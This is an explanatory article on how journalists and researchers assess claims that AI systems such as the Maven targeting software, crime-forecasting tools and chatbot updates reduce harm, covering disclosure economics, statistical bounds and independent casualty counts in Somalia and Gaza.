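# How outsiders test claims that an AI system reduces harm when the data is secret

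## What a harm-reduction claim says and what secrecy hides

A harm-reduction claim is a statement that using an artificial intelligence (AI) system leads to less harm than some alternative would. Armies make such claims about software that helps choose targets, police forces about software that forecasts crime, and AI companies about their chatbots' behaviour. The deployer is the organisation that runs the system, or the maker that speaks for it. It usually controls the records that could confirm or refute the claim and keeps most of them secret. Journalists, academics and campaigners who want to check the claim have to find other evidence.

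Palantir is the American data company behind the US military's Maven targeting software. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) reports a November 2026 statement to the news site The Intercept and the casualty monitor Airwars, in which a Palantir spokesperson called the technology critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". The software company Geolitica, formerly PredPol, told police departments that its forecasts of where crime would happen helped officers prevent it. OpenAI announced in 2025 that an update to the model behind ChatGPT had cut undesired responses in sensitive conversations, such as those about suicide.

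Palantir's claim is the vaguest of the three and concerns the most serious harm. The company has made civilian protection a theme of its public message, according to TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026). To judge the claim, readers need some idea of what Maven does.

### What targeting software does

The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to apply computer vision, software that recognises objects in images, to drone video that it had too few analysts to watch. Its best-known product is the Maven Smart System, a map-based program built by Palantir. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS that rests partly on unpublished Palantir documents, describes how an operator uses it. The program gathers feeds from satellites, drones, radar and intercepted signals, and computer-vision models mark possible targets with a yellow box. When the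 operator selects a target, the program compares time, distance and fuel for the aircraft or other weapons that could reach it. The operator then orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen.

Other targeting software assesses people instead of objects. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* presents a fictional scenario built from technologies that armies already use. In it, a program combines phone records, social media contacts and location data into a score from 1 to 10 for how likely someone is to belong to an armed group. An attack counts as an AI-assisted strike if machine-learning software helped to find, identify or rank the target, regardless of who approved the attack.

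### The four parts of a claim

To be testable, a harm-reduction claim has to specify four things:

1. The harm counted: which outcome, and who records it.
2. The exposure: the number of occasions on which that harm could have happened, such as strikes, crime alerts or conversations.
3. The comparator: the alternative against which harm is lower, such as the same force working without the system.
4. The attribution: the grounds for thinking that the AI system made the difference, and not a confounder, meaning something else that changed with it and could explain the result.

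Palantir's statement supplies none of them in usable form. "Protection of civilians" might mean fewer deaths, fewer injuries, or fewer wrecked homes and power stations. The spokesperson gave no number of strikes to measure exposure, and the journalist Shabibi notes in *Maven's dawn* (2026) that the number of US strikes in Iraq and Syria that Maven's algorithms aided remains classified. The comparator is even harder to identify. The word "critical" implies that the same army without Maven would hurt more civilians. But the spokesperson also credited the technology with deterring wars, a claim that no count of strikes could test because the alternative is a war that never began.

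When the BBC pressed Palantir's Louis Mosley on the risk that Maven might suggest wrong targets, he insisted that it was only meant as a guide, MyJoyOnline reported. That may well be right, but it makes it awkward for the company to claim credit for reducing harm. If officers make the decisions and bear the blame for errors, they also deserve some of the credit for the civilians they spare, and the software's share becomes difficult to isolate. Changes in the rules for strikes make this harder still. In Somalia, Airwars recorded more civilian deaths after Maven arrived, but Washington had loosened its restrictions on strikes at about the same time.

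A testable version, with invented figures, might read: "Last year 3 in every 100 strikes prepared with the Maven Smart System killed or injured a civilian, compared with 5 in every 100 that the same command prepared without it, under the same rules and in similar terrain." *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026) reports that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in the 2026 war in Iran. Public figures on how widely a system is used are rare. Even the Pentagon might have struggled to produce real figures for this comparison, because hardly any strikes in that war went ahead without Maven.

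The other two claims are stronger, though each has a weakness in the harm it measures. OpenAI made a clear comparison between a new model and an older one, but it counted undesired responses rather than injuries to users. The other claim is about crime, which is a real harm, but the police force that buys the software also records the crime.

### Counts, rates and relative reductions

Suppose an army carries out 100 strikes in a year, 10 of which kill or injure civilians. It then adopts targeting software, and the next year it carries out 300 strikes, 18 of which kill or injure civilians. The number of harmful strikes rises from 10 to 18, but the rate (harmful strikes divided by all strikes) falls from 10 per cent to 6 per cent. The absolute reduction in the rate is 4 percentage points, or four fewer harmful strikes in every hundred. The relative reduction is 40 per cent, because 4 is 40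 per cent of 10.

The army could truthfully announce a 40 per cent reduction in a year when harmful strikes rose by 80 per cent. A relative figure also leaves out the starting point. A chatbot that goes from 10 bad answers in 100,000 to 6 has improved by the same 40 per cent, but this prevents very few bad answers unless the chatbot has an enormous number of conversations, as the popular ones do.

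Total harm is exposure multiplied by rate. If the rate falls by a fraction r, total harm falls only if exposure grows by less than a factor of 1/(1 − r). For a 40 per cent reduction that factor is about 1.67, so an army that doubles its strikes does more harm overall even though the average strike does less. This matters for Maven, whose main selling point is speed. CSIS reports that the system helped the United States to strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, ten times what was possible before. If total strikes rose tenfold, the harm rate would have to fall by 90 per cent to keep total harm the same.

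They might not rise that much. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the White House counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days. That is about 340 a day, well below the opening pace. A defender of the software could add that a faster campaign may end sooner. But the rate alone cannot show whether civilians were better off.

The usual rate also does not capture how bad each incident was. Lewis and Ilachinski (2022), in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, a study for the military research organisation CNA, define it as the number of strikes causing civilian harm divided by the total number of strikes. A missile hit a girls' school in Minab on the first day of the Iran war, killing more than 170 people by Klare's account, but on that measure it is one harmful strike among thousands. They also warn that the rate depends on terrain, enemy tactics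 and the type of operation, so a rise does not necessarily reflect badly on the force.

Luck can also move a rate. Call the two rates p₁ and p₂, based on n₁ and n₂ strikes, and let p be the rate for both years pooled. If the software made no difference, chance alone would still open a gap between the rates, typically of about one standard error:

SE = √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Dividing the observed gap by the standard error gives the z value, z = (p₁ − p₂)/SE. Chance alone produces a z value above about 2 or below about −2 only one time in twenty, and most researchers treat that as the threshold for taking a difference seriously. In the invented example, the pooled rate is 28/400, or 7 per cent, the standard error is 2.9 percentage points and z is 1.4, so the 40 per cent reduction could easily be luck. With ten times as many strikes in each year and the same two rates, z would be 4.3. The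 formula assumes that one strike's outcome does not affect another's and that the counts are complete. When harmful strikes are very few, analysts use an exact test instead. A large z value makes luck an unlikely explanation, but it does not rule out any confounder.

### Four kinds of secrecy

Outsiders can rarely run even this simple calculation, because they lack the numbers. The reasons differ, and so do the gaps they leave.

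Governments classify military information mainly to keep it from the enemy. An enemy who knew which strikes began with a computer-vision detection would learn something about how to hide. Classification therefore tends to conceal how many strikes the software aided (exposure) and what it contributed to each (attribution). It can also conceal the harm. In 2025, US Africa Command stopped sharing casualty information and assessments of civilian harm from its airstrikes, according to Antiwar.com's *US Launches a Series of Airstrikes in Somalia, Civilians Reported Killed*. The command cited "operations security" for withholding details of units and assets. That is a sound reason to withhold those details, but a much weaker one to withhold the number of civilians killed, which the command used to share.

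Trade secrecy protects a company's investment from competitors, and it covers source code, training data and often error rates. Outsiders mostly lose attribution, since they cannot tell what the software did or how often it was wrong. They also lose any comparison the company ran against rival products or unaided staff. Commercial and military secrecy can overlap. *Pentagon certified Palantir as only supplier for artificial intelligence targeting tool* (Poulson, 2023) describes a redacted notice in which the Pentagon justified buying Palantir's proprietary software for Maven without competition.

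Records of harm are kept secret to protect people's privacy. Crime reports name victims, hospital files describe injuries, and a conversation with a chatbot may contain things the user has told nobody else. Publishing these records could hurt the same people again. Deployers can release totals instead, but researchers cannot use totals to link individual records, such as a crime forecast and the arrest that followed it. Attributing a change in harm to the AI system often depends on such links.

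Contracts add a fourth layer of secrecy. A supplier may let a police force see an unfinished product, or an AI company may let an evaluator see an unreleased model, if the recipient promises not to discuss it. Without that promise, there might be no access. The promise commonly covers trial results and the dates on which a system went into use. An outsider who lacks those dates cannot compare harm before and after the system was introduced, even if every harmful incident is public.

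Some of the evidence may be missing because nobody collected it, not because it is secret. US forces invaded Iraq in 2003 and began tracking civilian harm there in 2004. In Afghanistan, where the war began in 2001, US and international forces started only in late 2008, and Lewis and Ilachinski write that the original purpose was to counter outside allegations. They also point out that armies do not use the results of strikes to correct the models that predict civilian casualties beforehand.

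### The case for expecting less harm

The claims could still be true. There is a serious argument that AI could spare civilians, and Lewis and Ilachinski make it in the most detail. They start from about 2,000 incidents that CNA had analysed, in places including Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria, Somalia and Yemen, and ask how each kind of accident happens.

They find two main ways that attacks harm civilians. In collateral damage, the army attacks a genuine military target and hurts civilians nearby. In misidentification, it attacks civilians in the belief that they are the target. US commanders in Afghanistan assumed that they faced collateral damage, and their early attempts to reduce casualties failed because about half of the incidents were misidentifications. A precision-guided bomb doesn't help in those cases, because the army has aimed it at the wrong people.

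Within these two routes the study identifies narrower failures, several of which look like tasks that image-recognition software can do:

| How the harm happens | What AI might do |
|---|---|
| Operators lose track of a target and follow a civilian vehicle instead | Warn that the vehicle on screen is not the one they were following |
| Operators overlook a red cross or red crescent, for example on an infrared image | Recognise the symbol and alert the operator or the chain of command |
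| Civilians arrive after the army has estimated the likely casualties | Compare new images with those behind the estimate and flag changes, such as extra cars by a building |
| Someone walks or drives into the area at the last moment, while the operator has zoomed in on the target | Watch the wider area and send an alert |

The argument's strengths are that it begins with observed accidents, gives the software narrow jobs and has a precedent, though one without AI. After CNA's analysis of incidents in Afghanistan led commanders to change their rules on air strikes and checkpoints, civilian harm fell by 20 per cent within a year, and the rate per operation also fell where it could be measured.

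Parts of the idea have since been built into working software. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes two tools that Palantir engineers showed a reporter. One searches a set radius around a proposed target for schools, hospitals and housing, and the other uses AI to detect passing civilians. The customer decides how wide the radius is, which data the tool searches and how many checks to require. The same product could therefore protect civilians well in one army and barely at all in another, and outsiders do not see the settings.

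All of this concerns AI's potential to reduce harm, not a measured reduction. Lewis and Ilachinski took one fatal drone strike in Kabul and reasoned about which tools might have prevented it. They did not compare strikes with and without their proposed tools, and they call their study a first step. They also doubted whether armies would want such tools, because they had seen none choose equipment for its value in protecting civilians. Four years later, a former member of the Pentagon's civilian-protection centre reported in Just Security's *How Iran, Anthropic-DoD Dispute Show the Need for Protective AI* that they could still find no Pentagon programme devoted to using AI to protect civilians. Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, who thinks AI could help, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the speed it offers conflicts with the time it takes to check who is near a target.

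A case in CNA's own files is a good reason to insist on measurement. Forces in Afghanistan stopped firing warning shots at approaching cars because a few of those shots had hurt civilians. The precaution was sensible, but civilian harm rose overall because soldiers had lost one of their few ways to warn drivers. The analysts found this out because they had the incident records.

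## What can be inferred from silence and partial figures

Outsiders who ask for incident records like CNA's usually get nothing, or a total with the important part missing, but they can still learn something from either. Economists have studied what a buyer should conclude when a seller won't describe the goods, and statisticians know how much a total narrows the possible values of the figures behind it.

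### Why silence can count as bad news

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explains the basic result with boxes of apples. A buyer knows that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller may stay silent but may not lie. A seller with three apples could truthfully write "at least three" on the box and get a better price than for a box with no label. Any seller with at least one apple can gain in the same way, so a box with no label must be empty. A label of "at least six" must mean exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written seven. Since the seller expects buyers to reason this way, he prints the true number.

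Economists call this process unravelling. Smith illustrates it with students' grades in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, and the same reasoning applies to armies. Suppose many armies adopt targeting software that cuts their rates of harmful strikes by between 0 and 40 per cent, with every figure in that range equally common. Each army knows its own figure. If they all kept quiet, readers would assume the average, 20 per cent, and every army that had done better would gain by publishing. Once those armies have published, the silent ones range from 0 to 20 per cent, and readers assume 10. Armies between 10 and 20 then publish too, and the assumed figure drops to 5, then to 2.5. In the end, only an army with no reduction has no reason to publish.

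Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion with a salesman and a buyer, and called the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism". The argument needs all of the following premises:

1. The deployer has the figures, and readers know it.
2. Publishing costs nothing, and no rule forbids it.
3. Readers can check what the deployer publishes, so it can be silent or vague but cannot lie.
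4. The deployer wants readers to believe in as large a reduction as possible.
5. Readers notice when the deployer holds something back.
6. Readers think through the deployer's motives and assume the worst that its statement allows.

The third premise rules out many of deployers' statements. Grossman contrasts a diamond's weight, which anyone can check, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is too vague to check. Palantir's description of its technology as critical to protecting civilians is closer to the doctor's claim. In Grossman's model, a statement the seller will not guarantee is equivalent to silence.

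The sixth premise is doubtful for ordinary readers. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had volunteers play a game in which one player could show private information to another or withhold it. The informed players showed good news and withheld bad news, as the theory predicts, but many of the uninformed players were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback. Newspaper readers seldom get such feedback about armies because the true figures rarely come out, so a deployer with poor results may benefit from saying nothing.

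### Where the argument breaks down

Publishing often does cost something. In the standard model, which Smith credits to Jovanovic and Verrecchia, the deployer pays a cost c to publish, measured in the same units as the credit it receives from readers. It publishes only if its reduction is above a threshold T, where

T − c = the average reduction among deployers below T.

In the invented case, the average below T is T/2, so T = 2c. If publishing is as bad for an army as losing 5 percentage points of credit, armies with reductions below 10 per cent stay silent and readers credit them with 5 per cent. If it is as bad as losing 20 points or more, no army gains by publishing, even one with a 40 per cent reduction, and readers learn nothing from silence. In the lecture slides *Module 4*, Jiang (2025) calls readers' leniency towards silence a "benefit of doubt".

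How much leniency a deployer deserves depends on which figure it withholds. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) says that describing how a company trains a model to behave well will generally not expose a specific weakness, but describing the monitors and filters around the model could. Likewise, an army's log of what its software detected is more sensitive than a yearly total. The paper also says that developers may withhold evidence because it points to weak safety practices.

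A ban on publication is different because it also silences deployers with good results. What outsiders can infer from it depends on who imposed it and when. Palantir cannot release counts that the Pentagon has classified, so outsiders can infer little about the results from its silence. The Pentagon decides what to classify, so it has less of an excuse. Smith points out that a firm facing disclosure costs would do best to commit in advance never to disclose. If a blanket ban of that kind was adopted before anyone knew the results, it is not evidence about them. A ban is more suspicious if it was imposed after the results were known or if it allows favourable figures to be published. US Africa Command shared casualty assessments until 2025 and then stopped, which does not fit a blanket ban, although the change could reflect a general turn towards secrecy rather than bad results.

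Sometimes readers don't know whether the figures exist. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information even when releasing it would not hurt the firm's earnings. One explanation is that outsiders cannot tell a manager who has bad news from one who has no news. Let q be the chance that an army never measured its reduction. In the invented case, the threshold below which informed armies stay silent solves

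q(20 − T) = (1 − q)T²/80.

Readers assume that an army that publishes nothing has achieved a reduction in harm of exactly T. If one army in ten has no figures to publish, T is 9.6 per cent. If half have none, T rises to 16.6 per cent, a little below the 20 per cent average that readers would assume if they knew nothing.

The US military could use this excuse, since it says it has "no way of knowing" whether specific strikes used AI, as Airwars reported. Dye's model treats ignorance as a matter of chance, but an army chooses what to record. If outsiders give an army the benefit of the doubt when it has no data, an army that expects bad results has a reason not to collect any. Outside evidence can weaken the excuse. *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (Jung and Kwon, 1988) describes how, when investors learn bad news from someone else, managers may release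 figures showing that things are less bad, which reveals that they had the figures all along. An independent count of the dead could likewise lead an army to release figures it had withheld.

The deployer may also have many measures to choose from. An army could report deaths, injuries or harmful strikes, as totals or as rates, for any region and any period. Milgrom analyses a salesman who has a list of N facts and a buyer who can take in only k of them. The salesman reports the k most favourable facts, and the buyer assumes the rest are no better than the worst one reported. This inference works only if the buyer knows how long the list is. Milgrom suggested studying a list of unknown length but did not attempt it.

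A published improvement may also be due to chance. Suppose the software has no effect and the army checks 20 unrelated measures. Each has about a one in forty chance of showing an improvement with a z value above 2, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40 per cent. If the army publishes only that measure, the figure will be correct, and checking it will not reveal that the improvement was due to chance.

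### How much silence should change a reader's mind

A reader who isn't sure which excuse applies can still put a number on silence with Bayes' rule, which says how to revise a probability in the light of new evidence. Suppose the reader starts with even odds that a system reduces harm. The reader also judges that the deployer would publish figures with 60 per cent probability if the system reduced harm, and with 20 per cent probability if it did not. The probability of silence is then 40 per cent in one case and 80 per cent in the other, which gives

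P(reduces harm, given silence) = (0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 1/3.

Silence has lowered the probability that the deployer is effective from a half to a third. If a rule forbids publication whether or not the deployer is effective, silence is certain and the probability stays at a half. A reader who thinks such a rule is as likely as not should put the probability at about 44 per cent. Unravelling is the extreme case in which an effective deployer always publishes, so silence lowers the probability to zero.

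The conclusion also depends on how confident someone was beforehand. A person who was 90 per cent confident that the system reduces harm, perhaps because of CNA's analysis of how accidents happen, would still be 82 per cent confident after the same silence.

The 60 and the 20 are judgements, but outsiders can base them on the deployer's habits. OpenAI published its comparison of two models' responses in sensitive conversations, so it evidently can release such figures. Its silence about a later model would therefore be stronger evidence of bad results than silence from an army that never publishes. Companies also disclose bad news fairly often, as Smith notes, perhaps to build a reputation for candour or to avoid lawsuits. Silence is weaker evidence of bad results when the deployer is more willing to publish them.

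Refusals are easy to overcount. If an army turns down five requests under one policy, the refusals are roughly one piece of evidence. Counting them as five separate pieces would lower the probability in this example to 3 per cent without good reason.

### What a total reveals about its parts

Partial figures allow firmer conclusions than silence does, because those conclusions rely on arithmetic and not on guesses about motives. Suppose an army reports that it carried out 200 strikes in a year, that 100 of them were AI-assisted, and that 40 of the 200 harmed civilians, but does not say how many of the harmful strikes were AI-assisted. The harm rate for AI-assisted strikes could then be anywhere from 0 per cent, if none of the 40 were AI-assisted, to 40 per cent, if all of them were.

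Now suppose that nine tenths of the strikes, 180 of them, were AI-assisted. The highest possible rate is 40 out of 180, or about 22 per cent. The lowest rises from 0 to 20 out of 180, or about 11 per cent, because even if all 20 of the other strikes harmed civilians, the remaining 20 harmful strikes must have been AI-assisted.

The general formula takes three steps. Let h be the overall harm rate, s the share of strikes that were AI-assisted, a the harm rate of those strikes and u the harm rate of the unaided ones. The overall rate is a weighted average of the other two:

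h = s·a + (1 − s)·u

Solving for the unknown rate gives

a = [h − (1 − s)·u] / s

The army has not published u, but u is a rate and must lie between 0 and 1. Setting it to 0 gives the highest value of a, and setting it to 1 gives the lowest. Since a must also lie between 0 and 1,

max(0, [h − (1 − s)]/s) ≤ a ≤ min(1, h/s).

*Probabilistic Prediction for Binary Treatment Choice* (2021) derives these bounds in the same way and credits them to Duncan and Davis, who published them in 1953. In its example, public records may give the rates of obesity and of liver cirrhosis in a population, but not the rate of cirrhosis among obese people.

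| Share of the 200 strikes that were AI-assisted | Lowest possible harm rate of those strikes | Highest possible harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 0% | 80% |
| Half | 0% | 40% |
| Four fifths | 0% | 25% |
| Nine tenths | 11% | 22% |
| All | 20% | 20% |

If the army reports that a fifth of its strikes harmed civilians but not what share were AI-assisted, the rate of harm among AI-assisted strikes could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent. Publishing that share, without details of any strike, would narrow the range whenever the share is more than a fifth. For example, if half of the strikes were AI-assisted, at most 40 per cent of those could have harmed civilians. A breakdown by region can narrow the range further. Suppose the army carried out 100 strikes in the north, of which 90 were AI-assisted, and 10 of the 100 harmed civilians. In the south, it also carried out 100 strikes, of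 which 10 were AI-assisted, and 30 of the 100 harmed civilians. At most 10 harmful strikes in each region can have been AI-assisted, so the upper bound falls from 40 per cent to 20.

The economist Charles Manski has spent decades on this approach, known as partial identification, in which researchers report the whole range of values that the data allow. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, contrasts it with "incredible certitude", the habit of giving exact answers that rest on unsupported assumptions. But the ranges are often wide, as *Ecological Regression with Partial Identification* (2018) reports for the Duncan and Davis bounds.

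Assumptions can narrow the bounds. If half of the strikes were AI-assisted, and the aided and unaided rates differ by no more than 10 percentage points, the aided rate must lie between 15 and 25 per cent. But the deployer and its critics disagree about the size of that difference. Stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible, which Manski calls the "Law of Decreasing Credibility" in *econometrics for credible policy choice under uncertainty*. The bounds also depend on the army's count of harmful strikes being correct. If the true number could be as high as 60, and nine tenths of the strikes were AI-assisted, the upper bound on the aided rate rises from 22 to 33 per cent.

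### The missing comparator

Even a narrow range for the harm rate of AI-assisted strikes does not show that the software reduced harm. The totals in the example are consistent with a harm rate of 20 per cent in both groups, whatever share of strikes was AI-assisted. A high share also makes the comparison harder. If nine tenths of the strikes were AI-assisted, the harm rate for the 20 unaided ones could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent. The Iran war came close to this situation, since Maven supported almost all US strikes. A good outside count of harmful strikes would therefore give a good estimate of the harm rate with Maven, but almost no information about the rate without it.

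Suppose the army published both rates, and 10 of 100 AI-assisted strikes were harmful, compared with 30 of 100 strikes without AI. The rate is two thirds lower for the AI-assisted strikes, but that could be because officers use the software mainly in open country, where there are few civilians to hit. The right comparison is with the same strikes carried out without the software, which nobody can observe. *Mostly Unidentified?* (2019) calls this the problem of the missing counterfactual and describes Manski's worst-case approach, which fills in the unseen outcomes with the best and worst possible values.

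If all 200 strikes had been AI-assisted, between 10 and 110 of them would have harmed civilians, a rate of 5 to 55 per cent. If none had been, between 30 and 130 would have, a rate of 15 to 65 per cent. The software could therefore have cut the rate by as much as 60 percentage points or raised it by as much as 40. *Partial Identification*, an interactive teaching tool, shows that for a yes-or-no outcome this range always spans 100 points, whether the sample has 100 cases or 5,000. More records of the same kind do not narrow it, so researchers have to find a credible comparison, such as a trial that assigns the software at random.

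### Who should bear the burden of proof

When the evidence cannot settle a claim, there is a case for putting the burden of proof on the deployer, because it made the claim, benefits if people believe it, and holds the records. Outsiders may spend years estimating a number that the deployer could look up. This burden also gives the deployer more reason to disclose, since unravelling works only when silence counts against the deployer. Grossman argued that, under his premises, a law compelling disclosure adds nothing to a law against lying. Those premises fail for most secret AI systems, so there is a reasonable case for requiring some figures by law.

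Deployers can fairly object that some figures would help an enemy or an attacker, and a deployer that withholds figures for that reason should not automatically lose the argument. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* warns that demands for disclosure could also discourage companies from examining their own practices closely, for fear of finding something they would have to publish.

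A deeper objection to giving older methods the benefit of the doubt is that doing so can delay better ones. Manski describes how medical trials often compare a new treatment with the existing one and recommend keeping the existing one unless the difference passes a statistical test. This protects patients from useless innovations, but it can also deny them good ones that a small trial failed to confirm. Officers without AI kill civilians too, and nobody asked them to prove that their methods were the safest available. If the software works, each year spent waiting for proof means more deaths.

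One way to treat the two errors alike is to compare regret, the gap between the result of a choice and that of the best choice in hindsight. *Probabilistic Prediction for Binary Treatment Choice* judges medical decisions by their largest possible regret. In the example above, adopting the software could raise the harm rate by up to 40 points, while refusing it could mean missing a cut of up to 60 points, so adoption has the smaller maximum regret. Few people would approve a targeting system on such weak evidence. The calculation gives a death caused by new software the same weight as a death it might have prevented, which many people would dispute. It also ignores the number of strikes, which may rise if the software makes them faster.

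These arguments concern whether to use a system, not whether to believe a public claim about it. An army may reasonably try out software whose benefits are uncertain, but it should not tell the public that the software spares civilians until it has evidence. The deployer should bear the burden of supporting such a claim, and what it has to produce should depend on how much harm disclosure would do. Yearly totals of strikes, AI-assisted strikes and harmful strikes would give away little in most campaigns, and a deployer that withholds them deserves scepticism. Secrecy is easier to defend for logs of individual strikes, which the deployer could show to an inspector in confidence. An army that never recorded which strikes used AI cannot produce these totals or logs, but it also has no basis for saying that AI made its strikes safer.

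## Independent counts of the dead

Outsiders can measure the harm without the deployer's help. An army can keep its strike records and software logs secret, but relatives still bury the dead, neighbours post photographs and hospitals keep lists. Researchers can use this evidence to record deaths one incident at a time, or to estimate how many deaths the lists have missed. They can also ask a sample of households who has died.

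### How Airwars records a death

Casualty recording means documenting deaths and injuries incident by incident from public and local sources. Airwars, a London non-profit founded in 2014, has recorded 77,340 deaths in 12 conflicts, according to Airwars' *Casualty Recording*. Its researchers search local-language news and social media every day for any claim that an attack hurt civilians, and they archive every item they find. Sources include neighbourhood Facebook groups, pages of tributes to the dead, videos from the scene and armed groups' propaganda, which Airwars labels as such.

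They then merge all the reports of one incident into a single record. Suppose one post describes three deaths in a house near a market, a local news site reports five deaths at the same house, and a cousin later names four victims. The merged record gives a minimum of three deaths and a maximum of five, instead of adding the reports to get 12. Researchers use the date, the place and the victims' names to tell whether two reports concern the same attack. Airwars' *Methodology* requires images that prove a location before researchers can call it exact. A report that names a well-known school is not enough, because the bomb may have landed beside it.

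Finally, the researchers name the likely attacker and grade the evidence. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* shows how the grades work out for US strikes and raids there since 2007:

| Grade | Meaning | Incidents | Civilian deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed or Fair | The attacker has accepted responsibility, or at least two credible sources report the harm and the attacker probably struck nearby | 37 | 91–167 |
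| Weak | Only one source reports the harm | 25 | 89–98 |
| Contested | Sources disagree about who was responsible | 23 | 53–122 |
| Discounted | The dead were fighters, or someone else probably killed them | 14 | 11–20 |

Airwars' estimate for Somalia, 91 to 167 civilian deaths, uses only the first row. Adding the Weak and Contested incidents would raise it to between 233 and 387, so figures for two campaigns are comparable only if they use the same grades. The minimum and maximum show how far the sources disagree. They are not a statistical margin of error, and the true number could lie outside them if every source is wrong.

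An independent count is too low when nobody reports an attack, perhaps because the phone network is down or the whole family died. It also misses wounded people who die weeks later. It is too high if a source exaggerates, if researchers enter one victim twice under different spellings, or if a relative describes a fighter as a civilian. Blaming the wrong force makes one army's total too high and another's too low. That risk has grown in Somalia, where the government now also works with Turkey. In 2024, Airwars added a category for foreign forces that it cannot identify.

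Airwars acknowledges that it often cannot verify claims further. The United Nations mission in Afghanistan, by contrast, sent researchers to interview witnesses and visit sites where possible. Piper and Dyke (2021) write in *Airwars tally offers assessment of the direct civilian impact* that this method gives more certainty about each incident but can miss cases that only local people have reported.

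### Estimating the deaths on no list

Even a careful list is incomplete. Capture-recapture, a method that ecologists developed to count animals, uses the overlap between two lists to estimate how many deaths are on neither. If the lists contain n₁ and n₂ names and share m of them, the estimated total is

N = n₁ × n₂ / m.

Suppose a hospital has a list of 600 dead and a researcher has collected 400 obituaries, and 240 people appear on both. The hospital list then covers 240 of the 400 people with obituaries, or 60 per cent. If it covers 60 per cent of all the dead as well, its 600 names are 60 per cent of the total, which must be 1,000. The two lists together name 760 different people, so 240 deaths are on neither. Chance adds some uncertainty, with a standard error of approximately

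SE = √[n₁n₂(n₁ − m)(n₂ − m)/m³],

which is 32 here. The total therefore probably lies between about 940 and 1,060.

That margin depends on the lists being independent, meaning that a death on one list is as likely as any other death to be on the second. Real lists rarely meet this condition. A well-connected family in a city may both take a body to hospital and post an obituary, while a poor family in a village does neither. The overlap is then too large and the estimate too low. If 1,000 people died but the lists shared 320 names, the formula would give 750. The opposite can happen if families who register a death at a hospital see no need to report it anywhere else. With only 160 shared names, the formula would give 1,500.

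Matching errors have similar effects. If researchers miss a tenth of the shared names, perhaps because of different spellings, m falls from 240 to 216 and the estimate rises to 1,111. Mistaking two different people for the same person lowers the estimate.

A third list helps researchers account for dependence between lists. Each recorded death falls into one of seven patterns, such as "on the first and third lists only", and researchers fit a model to the seven counts to estimate the number of deaths on no list. The model can allow for pairs of lists that overlap more or less than independent lists would. *Deaths, injuries and detentions during civil demonstrations in Sudan* used this approach for part of the period it covered because two of its lists drew on social media. But it warned that all of its lists may have missed smaller towns, and no model can reliably estimate deaths of a kind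 that every list misses.

In a 2025 *Lancet* paper, Zeina Jamaluddine and colleagues applied the method to Gaza. Their first list came from hospital morgues, their second from an online form on which Gaza's health ministry asked people to report dead relatives, and their third from obituaries they collected on social media. The third list extended earlier work by Airwars, which had compared the names it found online with official lists (Airwars, *Traumatic injury mortality in the Gaza Strip*). Jamaluddine told AFP that the team kept only deaths that relatives, morgues or hospitals had confirmed (Al-Monitor, 2025).

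They estimated that 64,260 people died of injuries between 7 October 2023 and 30 June 2024, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 55,298 to 78,525. The ministry counted 37,877, which is 41 per cent fewer, according to *Gaza*, a summary of the study by the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, where Jamaluddine works. Some press reports, including Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Gaza war toll likely significantly undercounts deaths, says study* (2025), reversed the comparison and wrote that the estimate was 41 per cent higher than the ministry's count, when it was about 70 per cent higher.

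The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because it depends on the choice of model. Spagat, Pedersen and colleagues (2026), in *Violent and non-violent death tolls for the Gaza conflict*, note that other plausible models of the same three lists produced intervals ranging from 47,457 to 88,332. They add that two of the three lists came from the ministry whose figures the study was checking. Even the lowest of those numbers, however, is well above the ministry's count.

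### Asking households who died

Spagat and colleagues surveyed households instead of using lists. Between 30 December 2024 and 5 January 2025, interviewers from the Palestinian Center for Policy and Survey Research visited 2,000 households at 200 sites in Gaza. Fighting kept them out of Rafah, Gaza City and the far north, so they looked for people displaced from those areas in the tents and shelters of Khan Younis and Deir al-Balah, the two districts they could reach.

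In each household, one adult first listed everyone who had lived there on 6 October 2023, the day before the war began, and any children born since. The interviewer then asked what had happened to each person. Making the list first makes it harder to add a dead cousin from another household, whose own family might also report the death. Of the 2,058 households approached, 58 refused to take part.

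The sample covered 9,729 people, of whom 393 had died violently. The researchers weighted the answers to match Gaza's population by age, sex, home district and household size, so each violent death in the sample represented about 190 in Gaza. They estimated that 75,200 people, or 3.4 per cent of the pre-war population, had died violently by 5 January 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 63,600 to 86,800. The ministry's count for the same period was 49,090, or 35 per cent lower.

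A survey can also count deaths missing from strike records, such as those of patients who lost access to treatment. Spagat and colleagues estimated 16,300 non-violent deaths and subtracted the 7,716 they would have expected without a war. That left about 8,540 deaths (interval 4,540 to 12,500), far fewer than in some earlier projections, which put indirect deaths at several times the number of violent ones.

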